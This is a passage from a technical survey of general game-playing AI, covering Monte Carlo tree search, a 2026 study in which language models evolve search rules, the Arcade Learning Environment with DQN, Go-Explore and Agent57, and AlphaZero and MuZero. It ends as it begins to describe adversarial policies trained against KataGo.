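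The 2010 program searched the rules for patterns resembling pieces on squares, learned a value for each piece type from its simulations (roughly 5 for a pawn, 10 for a knight or bishop and 13 for a rook) and favoured capturing valuable pieces with less valuable ones. It scored about 97% at Skirmish against the 2007 version, compared with 45% for the 2009 version. But in TTCC4, a hybrid of several board games, it overvalued one kind of piece, and its score against the 2007 version fell from 77% to 51%. The 2010 program thus brought back knowledge about pieces, with some of its old risks, though it used that knowledge only to steer simulations and not to evaluate positions.

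Single-player puzzles are another weakness. Moves toward a solution surrounded by failures have a poor average result, so a program that chooses moves by their averages may miss it. For puzzles, CadiaPlayer also kept the best result it had found from each position, which raised its average score on five test puzzles from 62 to 74. Björnsson and Finnsson call UCT "helpless" on complex puzzles and say that nothing really replaces a well-informed heuristic. In Go, most of Crazy Stone's losses to GNU Go came from long forced sequences that random play almost never follows to the end.

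### What survived

Go programs using MCTS rose from weak amateur level in 2006 to strong amateur level on the full board within about five years, and to professional level on the 9×9 board. Most general game players had also switched to MCTS by 2011, according to CADIA (2011). AlphaZero later kept the tree search but replaced random playouts with a neural network's evaluations, and MuZero learned the simulator as well.

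In 2008, Finnsson and Björnsson had already listed, among their ideas for future work, combining simulation with traditional search by cutting simulated games short and evaluating the position reached. They didn't say where a good evaluation would come from.

The UCT formula had critics from early on. Coulom pointed out in 2006 that a gambler loses money on every bad pull of a slot machine, but a program loses nothing by simulating bad moves as long as the move it plays is good. Domshlak and Feldman later argued in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT was unlikely to be the best choice for decisions made under time pressure. Researchers proposed many alternatives with different ways of exploring or averaging, and a general player needs one that works across games.

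### Search rules written by language models, 2026

Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind used language models to search for a general game-playing algorithm (*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, September 2026). They divided a search program into two parts. The game-independent part determines which moves to explore, how to average results and which move to play at the end. The game-specific part suggests promising moves, estimates the value of positions and, in games with hidden information, guesses what the player can't see.

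The system received this template, 50 games in executable form from the OpenSpiel research library, and, as a reference, PUCT, AlphaZero's variant of UCT that gives a larger bonus to moves that look promising in advance. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash model proposed changes to the C++ code. AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system, compiled and tested the resulting programs and kept the better ones as parents for the next round.

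The main score measured how much of the available room for improvement a search rule used. If $F$ is its average result, $F_{\text{ref}}$ is PUCT's result with the same game-specific code and $U_{\max}$ is the best possible result, the score is

$$\frac{F - F_{\text{ref}}}{U_{\max} - F_{\text{ref}}}.$$

In a game with a maximum score of 1, if PUCT averages 0.2 and the new rule averages 0.6, the new rule has closed half the gap between PUCT and the maximum, so it scores 0.5. Sharing the game-specific code is important because an excellent evaluation function could otherwise make a mediocre search look good. Each of the five runs tested about 6,400 programs and cost about $5,400 in language-model input and output at list prices, not counting the computers that played the games.

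The run the team examined most closely produced BIFV-MCTS, which makes fairly small changes to PUCT. It explores more when there are more legal moves, by about 15% with 20 moves and 26% with 200, and by another 25% when the game has hidden information. UCT tries every untested move before repeating any, which takes many simulations in a game with 200 moves. BIFV-MCTS instead gives an untested move a value below neutral, and the penalty grows as the position receives more visits. It then plays the move with the most visits, using the averages to break ties. Removing any one of these features hurt performance when neural networks evaluated the positions, but the effects in other games were mixed. Other runs found different formulas, including one with no logarithm, so there doesn't seem to be a single right formula.

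The team then tested the evolved rules against 15 established versions of MCTS, with 50 milliseconds per move. The table shows the share of games in which the evolved rules ranked above two of these versions, averaged over the five runs.

| Test set | Games | Above PUCT | Above UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games used in training | 50 | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Held-out human-designed games | 19 | 62.2% | 59.7% |
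| Games generated for testing | 360 | 70.4% | 59.1% |
| Games with trained neural networks | 17 | 52.9% | 54.2% |

The 360 generated games are the strongest evidence that the rules are general, since neither the researchers nor the language model could have known them in advance. With neural networks, the result against PUCT is a tie within the margin of error. The percentages show how often the evolved rules ranked higher, not by how much. BIFV-MCTS came first in all four sets, but the team picked it for its consistency, so the averages over five runs are a safer guide. UCT also held up strikingly well. Twenty years on, with tuned settings and the same evaluation code, it finished level or ahead in about two games out of five.

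Specialised programs were far stronger than the evolved players. Against these programs' easiest settings, the evolved players scored 32–41% at Othello, at most 10% at 9×9 Go and at most 7% at chess. They lost nearly every game at higher settings. In Leduc poker, a small test game, the evolved search rule lost less to a perfect opponent than PUCT did (0.95 against 1.52), but a standard poker-solving method lost only 0.10.

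The main limitation, according to Li and colleagues, is that search improves the available knowledge of a game but can't make up for missing knowledge. They also acknowledge that evolving the game-specific code alongside PUCT may have biased the code in PUCT's favour. The process needs heavy computation before play, and adapting the search during play remains an open problem. CadiaPlayer, by contrast, had to do all its learning within the competition's time limits.

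### A simulator for every task

CadiaPlayer's use of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) was one of the best predictions to come out of general game playing. Twenty years after UCT, researchers are still improving the same loop. The prediction holds only where a program has a forward model, though Baier notes in *Research Summary* that MCTS doesn't need explicit transition rules, only something that can generate sample outcomes. Most real tasks don't offer even that. An agent negotiating by email can't try a thousand offers, see the replies and take them all back before choosing what to send.

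## Atari games and the Arcade Learning Environment

An arcade player sees a screen, pushes a joystick, watches the score and can't take a move back. In 2012 researchers, most of them at the University of Alberta, turned this situation into a test for general agents. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf et al., 2012) describes free software, usually called ALE, that connects a program to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977.

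### Why Atari

Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble real problems, and designed by someone else. Researchers who write their own test problems tend to write ones that suit their existing methods. Atari games avoid this bias because their programmers made them for entertainment. The console has over 500 games, including shooters, puzzles and sports. Its hardware is also very simple, with 128 bytes of memory, so a modern computer can run a game about a hundred times faster than normal.

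The agent receives a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in up to 128 colours, 60 times a second. It has 18 actions, the nine joystick positions with and without the button pressed. Its reward is the change in the score. Nobody tells it which shape on the screen it controls. Unlike players in the Stanford competition, it gets no logical description of the game and has to work out the situation from the picture.

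To avoid fitting their methods to the test, Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their programs on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and then ran them on 50 others, chosen at random from 123 suitable titles. They wrote that researchers should ideally use the test games only once and change nothing afterwards. The agent still practised on each test game for 5,000 rounds before they measured its score, so the protocol kept the test games out of the design process but didn't test the agent on unfamiliar games.

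The first learning agents were weak. They used hand-designed descriptions of the screen, such as which colours appear in which area, and did better than trivial strategies (random moves, or one action repeated) in only 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, the best strategy was to avoid playing, because that lost no points. The split between tuning games and test games was useful immediately, because a method that searched the screen for objects did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the others.

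ALE can also save and restore a game, so it can serve as a forward model. Bellemare and colleagues used this to run UCT, the search method CadiaPlayer used. On Asterix, UCT scored 290,700, while the best learning agent scored 987. Search beat both the learners and the trivial strategies on 49 of 55 games. But it took around 15 seconds to choose each action, which covered a twelfth of a second of play. The emulator paused during the search, whereas a real console would have kept running.

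### How the deep Q-network learns

The breakthrough came in 2013, when Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the hand-designed descriptions with a neural network that takes the pixels as input. They described this network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The Q-value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. An agent that knows only how good each situation is, $V(s)$, needs a forward model to find out where each action leads. With Q-values it can simply pick the action with the highest number. The correct values satisfy

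$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over whatever chance is involved, and $r$, $s'$ and $\gamma$ are the reward, next state and discount, as in the update rule for $V(s)$. DQN starts with random estimates and moves them towards satisfying this equation by repeating five steps:

1. *Look.* The program shrinks the screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four frames, since a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The network outputs a Q-value for every action.
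2. *Act.* The agent usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes moves at random, to discover things it would otherwise miss. The share of random moves falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
3. *Store.* A memory keeps the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. It holds the most recent million frames.
4. *Replay.* The program draws 32 of these experiences at random.
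5. *Learn.* For each one it computes a target, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, or just $y = r$ if the game ended there. It then adjusts the weights to bring $Q(s,a)$ a little closer to $y$.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the ball has just broken a brick for a reward of 1. If the network estimates the value of the best next action at 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. If the network had predicted 9.5, the update raises its estimate. Early in training, only the reward of 1 is informative, because the network's estimate of 10 is meaningless. After enough updates, the reward for breaking a brick also raises the estimates for the earlier moves that sent the ball there.

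Replay solves two problems. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so learning from them in order is inefficient. The agent's behaviour also determines what data it learns from. If it currently prefers to move left, its recent experience comes mostly from the left side of the screen, and training on that alone can leave it stuck with a poor strategy.

The target also causes trouble because it depends on the network that is learning. Raising the value of one situation tends to raise the values of similar ones, often including the next one, which raises the target again. The 2015 version of DQN therefore computes its targets with a second copy of the network, so the targets stay fixed until that copy is updated. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the program updates this copy less often to keep learning stable.

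Mnih and colleagues also counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. This let them use one learning rate for all games, but the agent couldn't tell a big bonus from a small one.

### Results in 2013 and 2015

The 2013 paper covers seven games. The human in the table is an expert player, whose score is the median after about two hours on each game. The last column gives the human-normalised score,

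$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}},$$

which is 0% for random play and 100% for the human.

| Game | Random | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human | DQN, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
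| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat every earlier learner in the table by a wide margin. The only method it didn't beat was an evolutionary one, on Space Invaders, and that method found one fixed sequence of moves that happened to score well. DQN's normalised scores on the seven games average 143%, above the human level, but it scored below the human on four games and reached about a tenth of the human level or less on three of those. Mnih and colleagues attribute these three failures to the need for strategies that extend over a long time.

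The comparison was also uneven in the amount of practice. DQN trained for 10 million frames per game, at least 46 hours at normal speed. The settings were identical across games with one exception, which the researchers made for Space Invaders after noticing that the usual frame-skipping made its lasers invisible. The change was tiny, but a strict version of the 2012 protocol would not have allowed it on a test game.

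DeepMind published a larger study in *Nature* in February 2015. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis 2015), the company's account for the public, reported that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level on over half. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks.

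DQN made almost no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms, keys and traps. When Machado and colleagues ran DQN again, it occasionally found a reward there by chance but never learned to collect rewards consistently.

### One recipe, many agents

Kumaran and Hassabis called the work "the first demonstration of a general purpose learning agent". The general part was the training method. For each of the 49 games, the researchers trained a new network from random weights on that game alone, so no network had to play more than one game.

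DQN's use of one training method on 49 games was an advance. Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge put in by hand, while DQN needed no built-in knowledge of boxing or driving. But the result is poor evidence of how well an agent will handle a game it has never played. A DQN network that has mastered Pong has no head start on Breakout, and may do worse than an untrained network if what it learned from Pong interferes.

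Most of the well-known Atari results are of this kind, including the 2020 claim that Agent57 beat humans on all 57 games. Machado and colleagues noted in 2017 that most researchers using ALE trained their agents separately on each game. Attempts to transfer skill between games covered only a dozen or so titles, mostly similar ones, and generally first needed an expert network for each game.

Researchers also neglected to separate the games they used for tuning from the games they used for testing. Machado and colleagues found that some had chosen their settings using the whole suite, and some had tuned them for each game. Readers of those papers can't tell how much of the score comes from the algorithm and how much from the tuning.

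### Games that repeat exactly

An Atari game in the emulator always starts the same way, and the same joystick movements always produce the same result. So an agent can get a high score by memorising a good sequence of moves, without using what is on the screen.

To show how serious the problem was, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, a program that remembers every sequence of moves it has tried and repeats the best one, occasionally making a random move in case it leads to something better. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

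Their remedy was *sticky actions*. On every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. An action usually starts on time, but about one in sixteen starts at least two frames late. These delays hardly matter to a player who is watching the screen, but they ruin a memorised sequence of actions. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of training.

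| Game | Brute, exact repeats | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, exact repeats | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

DQN passed this test, with its scores dropping noticeably in only a few of 60 games. This is decent evidence that it was responding to the screen.

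The original DQN results came from a single training run per game. Researchers also often reported the best version of an agent from any point in training, which hides cases where the agent learned to play well and then forgot how. Machado and colleagues recommended reporting the average score over the last 100 rounds at several fixed points, up to 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. By that standard, DQN was no better overall than a simple linear learner with carefully designed screen features, and each did better on an equal number of games. DQN's main advantage was that nobody had to design its features.

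### Games that change slightly

Switches on the Atari 2600 console let players choose alternative versions of many games. Machado and colleagues added these versions to ALE, and Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used them in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* to find out what a trained network had learned. They trained DQN on the standard version of each of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on the variants without further training. For comparison, they trained other networks from scratch on each variant for the same number of frames.

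| Game | What changes | Trained on standard game | Trained on variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway | More and faster vehicles, including buses | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| H.E.R.O. | Play starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout | Bricks are invisible until hit | 43 | 68 |
| Space Invaders | The shields move | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders | The shields move and the player's ship is wider | 140 | 699 |

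In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a road, and the sensible policy in every version is to go up and avoid the cars. A network that scored about 31 on the standard game scored 0.2 in heavier traffic, where repeating the best single action would have scored 5. Farebrother and colleagues also found that the network's results on two Freeway variants improved early in training and then got worse as it specialised, the classic sign of overfitting (learning the peculiarities of the training examples instead of the general pattern). In H.E.R.O., the network could reach level 3 or 4 from the start of the game, but it did very poorly when it began at level 5, which adds few new mechanics. Farebrother and colleagues suspected that it had memorised routes.

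Standard techniques against overfitting helped a little. In the Freeway variant with heavier traffic, they raised the score from 0.2 to 5.8. They helped more when the network kept training on the new variant. After another 50 million frames on the Freeway variant, it scored 25.4, while a network trained from scratch for 100 million frames scored 7.5. The first network had therefore learned something reusable, but it needed a lot more training to benefit from it. The experiment covers only four games and one algorithm, and scores vary a lot between runs, but the failures are too large and consistent to be noise.

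### Montezuma's Revenge and the problem of exploration

In many games, an agent pressing buttons at random soon scores a point and can build on that. Montezuma's Revenge requires a precise sequence of hundreds of actions between rewards. Bellemare and colleagues warned in 2012 that the game seemed to require planning far beyond what their methods could do, and UCT scored zero even though it could use the emulator to search ahead. Pitfall is harder still, with only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms and many small penalties, so learning agents learned to stand still.

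The usual approach was to give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. By early 2019 the best such method averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) argued that bonuses fail in two ways. An agent may use up the bonus along a promising route, move to another area, and then have no incentive to return. Or it may try to return to a distant spot and fail because the random moves it makes to explore also take it off a difficult path.

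Their algorithm, Go-Explore, avoids both problems by keeping a list of places it has been:

1. Shrink the current screen to a tiny grey image, 11 × 8 pixels with a few levels of brightness, so that similar situations look the same. Each distinct image counts as one place.
2. Pick a place from the list, with a preference for promising ones such as those it has rarely visited.
3. Go back there by restoring the saved state of the emulator.
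4. Explore from there with random moves, and add any new places, along with the moves that led to them.
5. After finding high-scoring routes, train a neural network to imitate them from the pixels, in a version of the game with random disturbances.

The improved version in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge under sticky actions, compared with 4,753 for an average human. With added knowledge of the game (the character's position, the room, the level and the keys), it averaged 1,731,645, more than the human world record of 1.2 million. On Pitfall, where no earlier agent had scored a point under sticky actions, it scored 6,954 without added knowledge, just above the average human's 6,463.

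Restoring saved states started an argument about whether the result counted. The finished network plays from the screen alone, but it learned from routes the program found using a forward model, so Go-Explore belongs one level above DQN on the scale of help in the first section. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that engineers already train many systems in simulators, especially robots. They used the same method to teach a simulated robot arm to put an object on a chosen shelf, a task on which a standard learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. Their defence is fair for robots with good simulators. They also built a version that plays its way back to earlier places instead of restoring saved states.

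### Agent57 and the price of 57 games

In March 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, which beat the human baseline on every game in the standard suite. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) argue in *Agent57* that high averages had hidden earlier agents' failures. DeepMind's MuZero had the best average of the agents they compared, yet it did no better than random play on Venture. In a blog post of the same name, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) looked at the hardest 5% of games and found that agents published in 2019 struggled with the same games as agents from 2012.

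Agent57 builds on DQN and adds a bonus for novelty. Its total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \beta\, r_{\text{novelty}},$$

and it learns 32 ways of playing at once, each with its own curiosity $\beta$ and its own discount $\gamma$. A controller chooses among them with a variant of the slot-machine rule behind UCT, favouring whichever has recently scored well in this particular game.

The discount matters most in Skiing, where the player receives the penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 1,000 steps away shrinks to 0.004% of its size, so it has almost no effect on what the agent learns. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, it keeps 90% of its size. Using the higher value everywhere makes learning unstable in other games, so Agent57 has to choose a value for each game separately.

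Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames per game, equal to more than two and a half years of continuous play. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years.

The claim of beating humans on all 57 games also needs qualification. Ecoffet and colleagues objected that DeepMind had tested Agent57 under easier, mostly deterministic conditions, without sticky actions. DeepMind reported the highest average scores reached during training, a practice Machado and colleagues had warned against three years earlier. The human baseline is also low for some games, at less than 1% of the world record on Montezuma's Revenge, although on Skiing it is close to the best possible time. Agent57 was still an improvement on earlier agents, because it no longer failed completely on any game.

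*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a successor to Agent57 that needed far fewer frames. A 200-fold reduction from 78 billion frames leaves roughly 390 million, or 75 days of play per game. In Alien, MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had 3,094 after a billion. Agent57 reached 252,890 after 90 billion frames, so part of MEME's advantage is faster learning rather than a higher final score. In other games, such as Asteroids, MEME did better after 200 million frames than Agent57 did after 90 billion.

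Seventy-five days is still about 900 times as long as the two hours of practice Mnih and colleagues gave their human expert. Other Atari research limits agents to about two hours of play, which rules out anything like Agent57's approach. People need so little practice partly because they already know what a ladder, a key and a skull are. An agent that starts with random weights must learn all of this from changes in the score.

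### How well Atari predicted what followed

Progress on Atari games was a good early sign of one capability, learning to act from raw images, but a poor guide to general competence. Few people before 2013 thought neural networks could do this. Kumaran and Hassabis hoped this kind of technology would lead to an assistant that could plan a backpacking trip through Europe. Assistants can do that in 2026, but they learned most of what they know from text.

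Developers still combine neural networks with reinforcement learning, and now do so with language models as well. Training a new network for every task did not become the way to build general agents. It requires a task that runs far faster than real time, can be restarted at will and provides a score, and few jobs meet all three conditions.

The Arcade Learning Environment's testing method had more influence than researchers' own practice suggests. Researchers often ignored its rule that test games be kept separate from those used to develop agents, and later checks showed why the rule mattered. The human-normalised score also became common, though an average of such scores can hide total failure on some games.

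The 2012 experiments gave a useful warning of which games would take agents longest. Bellemare and colleagues' search methods failed on only a few games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Eight years later, those two were among the last on which Agent57 passed the human baseline.

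## AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, keeps CadiaPlayer's kind of tree search but scores positions with a neural network that learns by self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one training procedure that produced a superhuman player in each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

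### The training loop

The network takes a position $s$ and returns two things. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ gives each possible move a probability, and the value $v$ estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights start out random, so at first both are worthless. Training repeats this cycle:

1. *Search.* Before each move of a self-play game, the program runs 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program passes that number back up the tree. There are no random playouts.
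2. *Play.* The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program draws its move from these.
3. *Score.* When the game ends, the rules supply the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. *Learn.* The program adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce $$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$ The first part shrinks as $v$ approaches the real result, and the middle part shrinks as $\mathbf{p}$ approaches $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last part discourages very large weights.
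5. *Repeat.* The updated network plays the next games.

The loop works because a network plus look-ahead plays better than the same network alone. Suppose $\mathbf{p}$ gives a move a probability of 10%, but the positions it leads to score well, and the search spends 400 of its 800 simulations there. The training target for that move is now 50%. After training, the network proposes the move before any search, and the next search can spend its simulations further ahead. The final result $z$ matters too, because without it the network would learn only from its own estimates.

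Within the tree, each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n},$$

where $Q$ is the move's average value so far (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), $P$ is the probability the network gave it, $N$ is the number of visits to the position and $n$ is the number of times the program has tried the move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper on AlphaZero's successor MuZero, give the setting of $c$ for both programs. It starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with $N$.

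In plain UCT, the bonus depends only on how often the program has tried a move. With $P$, it also depends on the probability the network gives the move before any search. The table uses the three moves from the CadiaPlayer example, with 100 visits in total, and adds made-up network probabilities.

| Move | Tries | Average | Total under UCT | $P$ | Total under AlphaZero's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
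| A | 60 | 0.55 | 0.661 | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.657 | 0.3 | 0.621 |
| C | 10 | 0.45 | 0.721 | 0.1 | 0.564 |

UCT returns to move C because it has tried C so few times. AlphaZero's rule stays with A because the network gave C a low probability and C's results so far have also been poor. If the network had given C 30%, C's total would be 0.79 and the rule would choose it next.

The difference is largest in games with many legal moves. An empty Go board has 361 points, so UCT would use nearly half of its 800 simulations trying each one once. Under AlphaZero's rule, a move with a probability of 0.1% gets a bonus of only about 0.04 even after 800 visits to the position, so the program never tries it. This saves many simulations but is risky if the network is wrong about the move. During training, the program adds random noise to $P$ at the current position so that it sometimes tries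 moves the network considers unpromising.

### Results in three games

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, with the same settings except for the amount of noise. Each match was 100 games at one minute per move.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
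| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs built on human knowledge and brute-force search. AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two.

The short training times are misleading because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPUs (chips for neural networks) to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network on those games. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one chip. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million.

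During a match, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero also benefits from averaging its evaluations over many positions, because its neural network's occasional bad errors tend to cancel out. The standard chess search takes maximums and minimums instead, which can carry the single worst error to the root of the search tree.

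The match conditions in chess probably favored AlphaZero somewhat. Stockfish ran on 64 threads with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, and because each move had a fixed limit of one minute, it couldn't save time for hard decisions. A better setup for Stockfish might have narrowed the margin, but AlphaZero didn't lose a game.

AlphaZero also had more help than "no knowledge except the rules" suggests. People designed the network's input for each game, a stack of 17 grids for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi, and arranged the 4,672 conceivable chess moves in another stack. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) summarises an objection by Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, who called AlphaZero a hybrid of learning and built-in human knowledge. He pointed out that it could not work out the rules or the idea of tree search for itself, or handle a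 variation of its game without more training.

### MuZero and the learned model

MuZero went some way towards answering the objection about rules. AlphaZero uses the rules during search to find the position after each move, the legal replies and the end of the game. MuZero replaces all of these with three functions, which it learns together as neural networks:

- a representation function $h$ turns recent observations, such as 32 frames of an Atari game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state $s^0$;
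- a dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a move, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$;
- a prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

To look three moves ahead, the program applies $h$ once and $g$ three times. The tree search runs much as before, but on hidden states.

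MuZero trains on recorded games. It starts from one observation, feeds in the five moves that followed, and after each move compares its predictions with the recorded reward, the policy that the search produced at that point, and the outcome of the game. The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough to redraw the screen, so it can leave out scenery that never affects the score. MuZero doesn't filter out illegal moves inside the search tree, but the network quickly learns to give them almost no probability because they never occur in its games.

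MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of Go, but MuZero's model of the game was good enough for it to play as well as AlphaZero even when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave both programs ten seconds a move, instead of the tenth of a second that MuZero used in training.

On the 57 Atari games, MuZero's median human-normalised score was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999%. The previous best agent, R2D2, learned without a model and scored 1,921% and 4,025%. MuZero used 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play, and R2D2 used 37.5 billion. A version of MuZero that reused old experience reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames.

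Planning helped MuZero much less on Atari than in Go. Its Atari scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and it already played well with one, in effect choosing whatever the network proposed. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that its models of the Atari games were less accurate. But search during training still helped. When they replaced MuZero's search-based training with the kind of Q-learning DQN uses, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended up much worse at it.

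MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and did worse than random play on Skiing and Solaris. A learned model doesn't help with exploration. If the agent has never found a reward, its model can't learn to predict one, and searching with that model gives no basis for preferring one route to another. Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied only the starting position of each game and did not use the sticky actions that Machado and colleagues had recommended two years earlier.

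The phrase "without any knowledge of the game rules" therefore needs qualifying, at least for board games. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames*, note that MuZero still needed a simulator to generate its games, and that people still designed the inputs and outputs for each board game. MuZero also relied on the simulator for the legal moves in the current position. These objections mostly don't apply to Atari, because every game has the same screen format and the same 18 actions.

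### AlphaZero as a general game player

AlphaZero learns a game from only its rules and self-play, so it seemed well suited to the Stanford competition, but its neural network had to be designed by hand for each game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020) introduced Generalised AlphaZero, which removes this requirement for games written in GDL. The program converts the rules into a propositional network, the circuit of logic gates that fast GDL players use, and feeds the state of every gate into a neural network whose size depends on the game. This neural network outputs a separate policy and value for each player, so the program can handle three players, cooperation and simultaneous moves.

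They tuned it on Connect-4 and compared it with a UCT player on other games, with two seconds per move. In Breakthrough it won 49 or 50 games out of 50 after about ten hours of training. It beat UCT in a three-player Pac-Man, mostly because it was good at playing the ghosts. In Babel, where three players build a tower together, it never did better than UCT.

The Breakthrough result is less impressive than it looks, because the UCT opponent used plain random playouts, which had already misled CadiaPlayer in that game.

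A full training run took about 30 hours on a desktop computer, whereas the competition allowed about ten minutes to study a game. Goldwaser and Thielscher reply that a competition's format shouldn't define the field, and that a system which keeps improving with more time is valuable in itself. That's reasonable, but it changes the question from how well a program plays a game it has just been given, which the competition measured, to how well it can play with practice.

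In *Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing (Student Abstract)* (2023), Maras, Kępa and colleagues tried to cut the practice time. They dropped the policy and kept only the value. Instead of self-play, they trained on games between ordinary UCT players, which 20 processor cores could produce in at most two hours. Over 13 combinations of game and board size, their player scored 75% on average against UCT with the same number of simulations, and 47% when UCT had ten times as many.

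The average hides a steep decline on bigger boards. In Hex, the player scored 83% on 5×5, 76% on 7×7 and 10% on 9×9. Maras and colleagues also say that a random playout is much faster than a network evaluation in their software. UCT would have done better with equal time instead of equal simulations, so the 47% is probably closer to the result in a competition.

Soemers and colleagues connected AlphaZero-style training to Ludii, a system with over 500 games written in its own rule language. Ludii has boards and pieces built in, so the same code can work out the network's shape for any of its games. GDL has neither, and Galvanise Zero, an AlphaZero-style player for GDL games, needed a handwritten function for each game.

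As with DQN, each new game required a new network and another full training run. MuZero trained on 40 TPUs for 12 hours per Atari game, so training on all 57 games would take about four weeks on the same chips. In *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, McEwan and Thielscher studied how to reuse a trained Generalised AlphaZero agent on new variants of a game, which is a much smaller step than moving to an unrelated game.

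### Weak players that beat superhuman ones

AlphaZero's results came from matches against strong opponents playing normally. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for opponents that played abnormally. They targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had trained by AlphaZero-style self-play for more than 15,000 GPU-days.

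Researchers trained an adversary, a second program, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned from its own moves in games against that copy. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run the network but didn't need to see its weights.

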